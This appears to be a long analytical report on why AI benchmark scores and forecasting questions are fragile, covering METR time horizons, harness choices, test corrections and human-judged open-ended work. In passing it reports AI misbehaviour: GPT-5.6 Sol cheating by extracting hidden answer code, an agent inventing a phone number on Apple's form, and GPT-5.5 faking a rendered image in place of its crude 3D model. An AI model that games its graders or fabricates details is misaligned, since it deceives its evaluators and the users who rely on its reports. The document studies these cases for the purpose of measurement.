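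In November 2026 OpenAI said that its GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the two models ran at different reasoning settings. Astra's score also covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks that had used a fallback model. If Fable scored s on its 113 tasks, full marks on the other nine would have added 9(1 − s)/122 to its score. That is 3.7 points if s was 50 per cent, so the missing tasks could have erased Astra's lead only if Fable's score was below about 25 per cent. A question about which model leads would probably resolve the same way despite the missing tasks, but a question about whether Fable reaches a certain score might not.

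Costa planned to forecast AI milestones from public records but ended up auditing the records. He collected data on 62 systems and 144 dated events, such as model releases, test results and corrections. He wanted to relate the computation used in training to the time horizon, a measure of the length of task a system can complete, published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Only seven of the 62 systems had a figure for both. Estimates of training computation were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, and none of the 35 open-weight systems, whose weights anyone can download, had a time horizon.

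Costa chose the systems by hand, so these counts describe his collection, not the whole field. According to METR's own log, it measured several open-weight models in 2025, including DeepSeek-V3, so the "none" probably reflects Costa's use of METR's newer test suite. It is more worrying for forecasters that 52 of his 71 quantitative results (73 per cent) came from METR, because most of that record changes at once when METR changes its method.

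### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an estimate. It then runs the model several times on every task and fits a curve:

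P = σ(β(log T₅₀ − log d)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

P is the model's chance of success on a task of length d, T₅₀ is the 50 per cent time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When d equals T₅₀, the bracket is zero and P is one half. METR chooses the values of T₅₀ and β that make the model's observed successes and failures most probable, giving less weight to each task that has many similar tasks in the suite.

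The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. For 80 per cent it is

T₈₀ = T₅₀ × (1/4)^(1/β).

If T₅₀ is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80 per cent horizon is 1.2 hours. Under this curve, the model has a 75 per cent chance of completing a two-hour task and a 30 per cent chance of completing a 48-hour one.

The hours in a 12-hour horizon describe how long the task takes a person. METR (2026) has tried to correct the misreading that the model works alone for 12 hours. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR times are new to the project, as a freelancer would be, so someone who already knows the code might need much less time.

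### How revisions move the horizon

In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced its original task suite with version 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and edited 53, taking the total from 170 to 228. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, so a question on whether it had a three-hour horizon would have resolved "no" under the old suite and "yes" under the new one. The horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. Because the estimates fell for old models and rose for new ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new suite is better but says that its tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the suite measures a slightly different quantity.

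METR then found a mistake in its curve fitting and corrected it on 3 March. The fit had included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve falls to 50 per cent at a longer task length, so the mistake had raised their horizons. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent.

Even without the mistake, better results can lower a model's measured horizon. In a post about its modelling choices, METR (2026) altered the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Opus 4.6 had failed a few very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit such failures only by sloping gently, so it reaches 50 per cent at a longer task length. Removing the failures allowed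 the curve to fall more steeply. A developer who made a model more reliable at trivial tasks could therefore change the resolution of a forecast question from "yes" to "no".

The curve is also poorly constrained for long tasks because the suite has so few of them. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31. Such timings are scarce because they take so much skilled work. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would take 3,200 hours. METR reckons that about 80 per cent of its estimated lengths are within a factor of four of the true length. When METR left out the roughly 15 per cent of tasks that are public, most models' horizons hardly moved, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40 per cent, to 7 hours 11 minutes, largely because this removed its strong results on five machine-learning research tasks.

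METR publishes wide intervals for this reason. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Most of the alternative analyses METR tried stayed inside its intervals. That is reassuring about the general trend, but a resolver has to compare a single number with a threshold, so a change within the interval can still alter how the forecast resolves.

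Revisions of this size matter less for a forecast of a date. If horizons double every 131 days, a 20 per cent cut delays the crossing of any threshold by about six weeks, and a 40 per cent cut by about 14 weeks. Such a delay usually wouldn't change whether someone correctly predicted the year in which a model would reach a 16-hour horizon, but a prediction of the month could be right or wrong because of a regularisation term.

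### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The grading rule can matter far more than the curve. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, for instance, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
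|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

The middle figure is so uncertain because discarding the runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. An increase from 11.3 to 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or 20 months of progress at 131 days per doubling.

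A question on whether any model would reach a 24-hour horizon by July could resolve either way on these figures. METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, so a resolver would have good reason to use 11.3 hours and rule "no". But METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It also believes that prompts and task instructions affect how often a model cheats, so two evaluators with the same grading rule could still get different horizons.

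The resolver might instead use METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which includes only estimates that METR is willing to stand behind. In September, its newest addition was still Claude Mythos Preview, from May. METR warns that it has limited capacity and that the tracker is not a complete record of the most capable models. Forecasting the highest horizon on the tracker therefore partly means forecasting which models METR will have time to test.

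### One model, two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores from September, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent, came from different harnesses. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and the higher score came from a "Provider Adapter" harness that rival developers can't use. OpenAI led with the higher score in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

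Both scores are valid. The higher one better shows what Astra can do with software that suits it, and the lower one is better for comparing developers. But suppose a forecasting question was "Will a model exceed 80%?", with no harness specified, and a forecaster answered 0.2. Under the Standard harness, with Astra as the best model, the question resolves "no" and the forecaster's Brier score is (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. Under the Provider Adapter harness, it resolves "yes" and the score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, which is 16 times as bad. Someone who answered 0.8 would get the same two scores in reverse, so the choice of harness also determines which forecaster looks better.

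Better knowledge of AI would not have helped either of them. A third person who knew both of Astra's results in advance, but thought the resolver equally likely to use either harness, would do best to answer 0.5. They would score 0.25 whatever happened, the same as someone who knew nothing about the subject.

### Corrected, saturated and refreshed tests

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, with 50 problems, the best score was about 5 per cent. In June 2026 Epoch released a second version, which dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and has 43 problems in Tier 4.

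Corrections like this improve the test but complicate any forecasting question already open. Suppose that seven of 50 problems have wrong answers in the key, and that a model solves 35 of the 43 sound ones. It scores 70 per cent on the faulty version and 81 per cent once the maintainers drop the seven bad problems. The correction alone takes it past an 80 per cent threshold that had looked out of reach. A forecaster could reasonably have allowed for some errors in the key, but would also have had to guess whether Epoch would find them before the deadline.

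Three months after the correction, Astra had almost reached the maximum score on Tier 4. *GPT-6 Astra* (Latent.Space, 2026) gave the model's score as 97.6 per cent, while OpenAI gave 98. Both figures fit 42 problems out of 43, so the answer to a question with a threshold of 98 per cent would have depended on rounding. Epoch has since declared the tier saturated, meaning that top scores are too close to the maximum to tell systems apart. A question that asks whether next year's models will beat this year's on Tier 4 can now produce little except ties, even if next year's models are much better at mathematics.

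Some maintainers try to avoid this by continually adding new problems, but then a forecast of the top score depends on problems that nobody has written yet. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and experienced forecasters, has used one such benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, which consists of competitive programming problems. A hypothetical model might solve 90 per cent of easy problems, 50 per cent of medium ones and 10 per cent of hard ones. It would score 58 per cent on a set that is 40 per cent easy, 40 per cent medium and 20 per cent hard. If the next set swapped the shares of easy and hard problems, the same model would score 42 per cent.

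A drop like that would be obvious if the maintainers reran the old model. If they tested only new models, improvements in the models could offset the harder problems, and leaderboard scores would look flat. Forecasting each difficulty level separately removes most of this effect, provided that "hard" means the same thing from one set to the next.

### Fixing the version, the harness or the link

A question writer can name the exact version of the test, which takes only a few words and would have settled the three-hour question about GPT-5. But somebody then has to keep running the old version until the question resolves. When METR moved to version 1.1, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. An old test can fall out of use in much the same way. A frozen version also keeps its known errors. Leading benchmarks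 often saturate within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues, so a version named in a five-year question will probably saturate before the question resolves.

METR has already changed the task suite behind its time horizon measure. It warned in May that version 1.1 is unreliable above 16 hours, and it published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports second-hand that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks of about a working week. A forecasting question tied to version 1.1 could not have measured such a result reliably,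 while one tied to "METR's latest suite" could have, but only by asking forecasters to predict results on a test they had never seen.

Naming the harness is just as easy, and for ARC-AGI-3 it would have removed the ambiguity. It is harder for METR, which tries each model on a small set of practice tasks and then picks a harness that suits it. A question can name that procedure, but the procedure leaves room for judgement. Even small differences between harnesses can matter. When METR ran its original tasks on both its old and new evaluation software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes on the old software and 164 on the new, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Some of that is chance, since results vary from run to run, though o3's average score was significantly higher on the old software. A harness fixed for years may also put later models at a disadvantage, as developers build them around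 newer tools. The question writer could ask one question for each harness. That would double the forecasters' work, but the gap between their answers would show how much they expect the software to matter.

The third remedy is to let the test change and convert scores between versions, using models tested on both. Costa did this for METR's two suites. He plotted the logarithm of each model's new horizon against the logarithm of its old one and fitted a straight line. A slope of 1 would mean that every horizon changed by the same factor, which would be easy to correct for. The fitted slope was 1.206 (95 per cent interval 1.021 to 1.390). At that slope, if one model's horizon is twice another's on the old suite, it is about 2.3 times the other's on the new one.

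The line was fitted to only seven models, and it may not describe the ones forecasters care about. METR's January announcement also lists seven models with horizons on both suites. The same regression on those figures gives a slope of about 1.26, but without the two early GPT-4 versions it is about 1.03. So the slope seems to exceed 1 almost entirely because of two old models with horizons of a few minutes, and for recent models multiplying horizons by a constant might work nearly as well. Five models are too few to be sure. Costa calculates that detecting a 10 per cent departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31 shared models, all of which would have to be still available and run on both suites.

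The slope of a link between two benchmarks also depends on the scale used. For six models tested on both MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, Costa found a slope of 1.312 on the raw percentages and 0.976 after a logit transformation, which stretches out differences near 0 and 100 per cent. A question writer who plans to use a link should therefore publish the formula with the question, because a resolver who chose the scale afterwards could often determine the outcome.

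Even a published conversion formula gives a range rather than a single threshold. Suppose a question asks about a horizon four doublings above the average of the linked models on METR's old suite. Counting only the uncertainty in Costa's slope, that corresponds to between 4.1 and 5.6 doublings on the new suite, so the longest horizon in the range is 2.8 times the shortest. The question's writer also has to specify how it resolves if the best model's horizon falls within that range.

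## From benchmark scores to open-ended work

Even if a question writer fixes a benchmark's version, harness and scoring formula, the question still covers only work that has an answer key. Much paid work is open-ended, meaning that nobody can fully specify success in advance or grade the result automatically. For example, a client may see at once that an advert looks amateurish, but may not have been able to say beforehand what would make it look that way. Several research groups have recently had people judge AI systems on open-ended work, and these people's judgements often differ widely from the systems' benchmark scores.

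### Errors in both directions

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that any task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to optimise for. Companies train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task repeatedly and training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that a grader marked correct. A benchmark comes with a grader, so companies can easily train models on it. Harbor, a leading platform for running benchmarks, is also a training platform.

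Optimising for a score can even make a system less useful. Suppose a medical model can reliably answer 60 of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each. It scores 60 per cent if it responds "I don't know" to the rest, and about 70 per cent if it guesses at random instead. A doctor would still be safer using the model that responds "I don't know".

Kapoor and colleagues also give reasons why benchmarks understate ability. An agent (an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools) may be able to book a flight but score zero because the website requires proof that the user is human. A person could clear that obstacle in seconds, but nobody wants to do this for hundreds of tasks whenever a new model comes out. Long tasks can also be expensive to run. One Anthropic researcher spent about $20,000 having Claude write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into a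 form a computer can run. Even at $1,000 a task, a benchmark of 300 tasks would cost $300,000 per model, so benchmark designers choose cheaper and shorter tasks.

Average scores can also understate what an agent can do at its best. An agent that succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts gets a benchmark score of 5 per cent, but in 20 independent attempts it has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Such an agent is valuable to anyone, including a criminal, who can easily tell which attempt succeeded.

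The two kinds of error needn't cancel out. Overstatement is probably worse in programming, where automatic graders are plentiful, and understatement is probably worse in work that involves awkward websites or large budgets. A forecaster who knows only the score can't tell which way to correct it.

Kapoor and colleagues propose supplementing benchmarks with "open-world evaluations". Researchers give an agent one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting, help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability they are studying, and then read the record of what it did. The results can't rank models reliably, because chance differences between runs may be larger than differences between models. They can also be hard to interpret. A C compiler written by Claude passed 99 per cent of a standard set of tests and could compile the Linux kernel, but its output was less efficient than what GCC, an established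 compiler, produces with its optimisations switched off. One user reported that Claude's compiler couldn't compile "hello world", the traditional first program for beginners. A forecasting question on whether AI would write "a working C compiler" could have resolved either way.

### An app taken through Apple's review

CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) is Kapoor and colleagues' project to run such evaluations regularly. In the first, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They cared less about the programming than about the bureaucracy, which includes security certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and a review by Apple's staff.

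The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. The researchers gave it a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. Setting this up took about eight hours of their time and $50 in model fees. They fixed several faults during two dry runs that ended before submission.

In the real run, the agent needed about 45 minutes and about $25 to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything. For the next ten days, it checked every five minutes whether Apple had decided, which accounted for nearly all of the total cost of about $991. Partway through, without prompting, it handed the checks to subagents and shortened its notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

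Apple approved the app. The researchers had intervened five times, but they blamed four of these on Apple's rules or a crash in the harness. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it had lost track of login details they had given it earlier. They later found in the logs that the agent had also made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for a real one. The app also has a sound switch that does nothing, and its store listing includes a badly formatted screenshot.

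A forecaster could have predicted several things about this experiment, with different results:

| Question | Outcome | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Will the app appear in the App Store? | Yes | Apple's approval |
| Will the agent do it with no human help? | No | Apple requires a person for some steps |
| Will it do it with no avoidable help? | No | The researchers' view of which help was avoidable |
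| Will Apple approve it within a week? | No | The ten-day wait |
| Will it cost less than $1,000? | Yes | Leaving out the $50 for setting up |

The first question is the best of these, because anyone can look in the store and Apple had no stake in the experiment. But Apple approved an app with a broken switch, so a "yes" is weak evidence of quality. The second question would resolve "no" however capable agents became, unless Apple changed its rules. The answer to the cost question depended mainly on how often the agent checked for a decision. OpenClaw checks every 30 minutes by default, but the researchers had shortened the interval to five.

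None of these questions covers how often such an agent would succeed. An agent with a 10% success rate would still have a one-in-ten chance of succeeding in a single-run experiment. Apple's reviewers also raised no objections, so the experiment didn't test how the agent would respond to a rejection.

### Patches that pass the tests

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 patches (code changes) that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers decide which patches an open-source project accepts. These four work on three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and their reviews covered 95 of its 500 tasks. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. The models were released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and all but 31 of their patches had passed the benchmark's automated tests.

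The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They would have accepted only 68 per cent of these, so METR divided the AI systems' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing.

METR's counts imply that the models passed the automated tests on about 56 per cent of the tasks, while the maintainers would have accepted patches for about 21 per cent. The raw gap is 35 percentage points, and METR's adjustment reduces it to 24. Some of the rejected patches were merely badly written or ignored a project's conventions, but others broke code elsewhere in the program or didn't fix the original problem.

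A forecaster could subtract 24 points from future scores if the gap were stable, but METR can't tell whether it is. Across all five models, the maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores. When METR left out GPT-5, the only model that had not set a record on release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

METR doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt each and got no feedback, whereas a human programmer would usually revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems.

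Automated tests can also be too strict, as OpenAI found in its audits, often because programmers wrote them to check one specific change. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 tasks, that had failed the tests, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected work on only one task. With a sample that small, the true share of such tasks could be as high as about 19 per cent.

### Research questions without a published answer

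Research is harder still to grade automatically. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, introduced shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, had it write its own paper, and asked original authors to grade the result. The agent couldn't look up the findings, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

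They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with tables receives data unlike the data it was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 of model credits each, plus additional computing power for experiments. They had six days to work, including an extension.

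The persona paper got 2 and the other got 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. The graders found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents dropped those ideas after small, weak experiments. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. A separate AI reviewer rejected every draft, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent.

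Before the experiments, Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 collaborators for predictions. The median forecasts were a 30 per cent chance that a paper would earn at least a "weak accept", which didn't happen, and a 60 per cent chance that the agents would produce some findings of interest to the original authors, which did. These forecasts earned Brier scores of 0.09 and 0.16. Nine of the 11 who answered another question wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix. So people can make scorable forecasts about open-ended work if they agree in advance whose verdict will count.

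The verdicts have weaknesses. The graders knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. A further run on the second question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, had many of the same faults. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days instead of leaving much of it unused. The result makes it less likely that the faults came from one model or harness, but two research questions are still a very small sample.

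### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers more kinds of work, with 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, design and video animation. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, an average of about 25 hours each. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional produced. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

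*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) reported a best score of 2.5 per cent, or six projects. In mid-2026 the trade publication HRD still described progress as minimal, in *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. Then in July the Center for AI Safety, which created the index with Scale AI, reported scores of 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5 in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A forecast extrapolated from the first half of the year would have been badly wrong within weeks.

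Part of the increase may come from the set-up. The centre used stronger harnesses and added a "critic" agent that sends poor work back for revision. It also raised the spending limit from $50 a project to $150 for Fable 5, which costs more for the same amount of text. These choices are reasonable for measuring what the best available system can do, but they make it hard to tell how much the models themselves improved.

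The top score has also changed slightly since it was first published. The newsletter Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave 16.1 per cent for Fable 5. No whole number of projects out of 240 gives 16.1 per cent, so the first figure was probably based on fewer projects. A question with a threshold of 16 per cent would have resolved "yes" on the first figure and "no" on the current one.

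Even a very high score on the Remote Labor Index wouldn't mean that AI could replace freelancers. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the index and two similar benchmarks, including OpenAI's GDPval. They expect progress on all three to go along with practical usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, whereas a working designer also has to find out what the client wants and cope when the client changes their mind.

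OpenAI designed GDPval for experts to grade by hand, but Kapoor and colleagues note that people commonly report scores from GDPval-AA, a version graded by a language model. A forecasting question about "the GDPval score" therefore has to specify whether experts or a language model will do the grading.

### The cost of a human verdict

Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each one took days of work from experts on its exact question. An agent whose papers were good enough half the time would still fail on both a quarter of the time. Estimating its success rate to within 10 percentage points would take about 100 papers, and few researchers would volunteer to grade that many.

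Experts also disagree with each other. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, and they reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. If the conference had repeated the process, it would have rejected about half of the papers it accepted. The maintainers in METR's study turned down nearly a third of the human patches that their own projects had previously accepted.

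Such disagreement biases an estimate as well as making it noisier. Let a be the share of work that is truly acceptable, s the chance that a reviewer accepts acceptable work, and f the chance that a reviewer accepts unacceptable work. The share that reviewers accept is

R = as + (1 − a)f, so a = (R − f) / (s − f).

The maintainers would have approved about 37.5 per cent of the AI patches that passed the automated tests. METR divided this by 0.68, the share of human patches the maintainers approved, to estimate that 55 per cent of the AI patches were acceptable. This assumes that all the human patches were acceptable and that the maintainers never approved a bad patch. If they approved one bad patch in ten, the estimate falls to 47 per cent. METR had only a rough measure of how often the maintainers approved acceptable patches, and it could not measure how often they approved bad ones without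 a set of patches already known to be bad.

An automated judge costs much less and can apply the same standard every time. The Center for AI Safety built one for the Remote Labor Index, an agent that opens both pieces of work and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The centre adjusted it to match human verdicts on four older models, whose average score was 3.3 per cent, and then tried it on two newer ones:

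| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge went wrong on a new model whose work differed from that of earlier ones, which is the kind of case that forecasts are about. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, when its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in professional software, which today's agents still operate poorly. Developers who trained their systems against this judge would probably get more fakes.

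An automated judge can make errors of this size and still agree with people most of the time. This one could have agreed with the human evaluators on as many as 88 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects while nearly tripling its score, because most of the work was clearly bad. The centre reports that GDPval's automated grader agrees with experts only about five percentage points less often than experts agree with each other. That isn't very reassuring on its own, because a forecaster would also need to know whether the grader's mistakes mostly raise scores or mostly lower them.

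The judge did rank the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. An automated judge might therefore be good enough to resolve a question about which model will do better, if the gap is large. But this judge would have wrongly resolved a question about whether any model will pass 15 per cent as "yes", because it scored both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 above that threshold and people did not.

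### Failure to generalise, unreliability or slow adoption

At least three things could explain why high benchmark scores haven't led to equally good results in practice. AI systems may fail to generalise from the tasks they trained on to messier ones. They may have the necessary skills but apply them unreliably. Or they may already be good enough, but employers have been slow to use them.

Slow adoption can't explain the results above, because the researchers had already put the agents to work. It could explain why AI has had less effect on the economy than such results would suggest, but not in cases where people already use the tools. In early 2025, when the best models could solve 40 to 52 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. To test the explanation more widely, researchers could follow teams that already use AI heavily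 and compare how much code they write with how much finished software they release. If the code increases and the releases don't, something other than slow adoption is holding those teams back.

Repeated runs would help to separate the other two explanations. Two agents might each complete 40 per cent of a set of projects, the first by always succeeding on the same 40 per cent and the second by having a 40 per cent chance on every project. If each agent tried every project five times, the first would still have completed only 40 per cent of them at least once, while the second would have completed about 92 per cent. The second agent has a reliability problem, which a good checker could largely solve by picking out the successful attempts.

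The existing evidence suggests that agents consistently fail at some kinds of work. If they failed mainly through occasional slips, they should do worse on longer projects. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, for example, will complete 37 per cent of 100-step projects but only 2 per cent of 400-step ones. But success on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as projects get longer, though it does on the programming tasks behind METR's time horizons. The kind of work seems to matter more than the length. Current models take minutes to finish some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music or test a video game as it runs. Similar mistakes also appeared in all five runs of the shadow evaluations, including two pilots.

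Unreliability still explains some of the failures. The CRUX agent asked for help when it lost its login details but invented a phone number when it needed one, and a missing skill doesn't easily explain that difference. METR's result may not be due to either problem, if clearer instructions and a round of feedback would have made most of the patches acceptable.

An agent may fail at a project because the project is hard or because the agent lacks a tool, such as software that lets it hear audio, rather than because it generalises poorly. To separate these causes, researchers would first have to supply the missing tools, then compare agents' performance on familiar and unfamiliar projects that skilled people find equally difficult. If agents did much worse on the unfamiliar ones, poor generalisation would be the most likely cause. To choose those projects, researchers would need to know what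 the agents had trained on.

Repeating the runs is easier, though not cheap. Five attempts at every project in the Remote Labor Index would produce 1,200 pieces of work for people to judge, and at Fable 5's spending limit the attempts alone could cost $180,000. A random sample of 40 projects would cut the number of pieces to 200. With a success rate of about 16 per cent, roughly six of the 40 projects would succeed at least once in five attempts if the same projects failed every time, and about 23 would if every project had the same chance on each attempt.

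## Tests built to stay new, and scales that span many tests

Human judges are too expensive for most forecasting questions, so many researchers have kept automatic grading and tried to improve what it measures. Some look for test items that no system can have seen. Others combine results from many tests into a scale that can outlast any one test. Others measure how well people can predict a model's results.

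### Secret, recent and generated items

The owner of a held-out set keeps its items from developers and the public. The original version of FrontierMath Tier 4 is a typical case. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch published two of the problems as samples and scored models on the other 48. Epoch runs the tests itself. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48, or 13 per cent.

The secrecy is rarely complete. Epoch tested some models through their developers' web apps, so those companies received the questions, though not the answers. OpenAI commissioned the first FrontierMath problems and had access to most of them, with solutions. A forecasting question that relies on a secret test should specify who must not have seen the test.

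A secret test can lose its value even if nothing leaks. Saxon and colleagues point out that models also overfit to hidden test sets that never change. Picking the best-scoring of many versions also inflates the reported score (the winner's curse), which the test's owner can reduce by limiting how often each developer may submit. Small sets also give noisy scores. With 48 problems, a score of 13 per cent has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

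A held-out set makes a resolver's job easy because the owner publishes a single number, but nobody else can check the items. The owner can partly fix this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the set before forecasting starts and the items after the question resolves. Anyone could then confirm that the owner hadn't changed the items, although the test would no longer be secret.

Evaluators can also use items that nobody had published when the model's training ended. In a project called First Proof, mathematicians contribute problems from their own research that they have solved but not published. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the project's second round, in which the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems and thirty referees reviewed the 39 submissions. For seven of the problems, at least one system's submission passed. The contributors knew that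 every problem had a solution and that no system could have looked it up. But referees have to repeat this work for each new system.

A new set of items may also be harder or easier than the last. Costa recommends linking successive versions with shared items or systems, chosen to cover a wide range of scores. Suppose each year's test has 100 problems, 20 of them from the year before. Last year's best model scored 60 per cent both overall and on those 20. This year's best model also scores 60 per cent overall, but 75 per cent on the 20 old problems. Either the model is better and the new problems are harder, or the old problems have leaked. Only the shared items allow a comparison, but they are also the most likely to have leaked.

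A program can generate new test items on demand. Saxon and colleagues propose this for narrow jobs such as an airline's customer service. One language model would play a series of difficult customers, such as a child pranking the system or a stranded traveller, and fixed rules would check whether the airline's chatbot had promised anything against company policy. With a simpler generator, a resolver could create the test after the deadline from a number nobody could have predicted, such as a lottery draw. Anyone could then use that number to recreate the same test.

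Most test generators produce new items of a familiar kind, such as arithmetic problems with the names and numbers changed. Developers can train on millions of items from a generator if it is public, but if it is secret, the resolver has to trust its owner, as with any held-out set.

### Problems nobody has solved

An unsolved problem is new to the developers as well as the system, so it meets Chollet's stricter standard for a new case without anyone having to keep it secret. But its answer can be hard to grade. Epoch's FrontierMath: Open Problems uses problems whose answers, such as a graph with unusual properties, are hard to find but easy for a program to check. Most open problems in mathematics don't have answers like that, because they ask for a proof of a general statement. Epoch removed two problems in July 2026 because the checking programs might have missed correct solutions. It also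 estimates that 10 to 40 per cent of the problems can't be solved in the required form. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says that a solution counts towards the headline result only once a mathematician has confirmed it.

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch released in September 2026, requires formal proofs instead. Its 68 conjectures come from problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, one of the benchmark's two creators, runs a website that catalogues these problems, and he picked the ones he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 that were still open. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

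AI companies had already announced solutions to several Erdős problems. But as the mathematician Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture, people announce successes but not failures, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate. Epoch therefore gave every model one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, or 3 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

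Epoch also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Counting every attempt, Astra resolved five conjectures:

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

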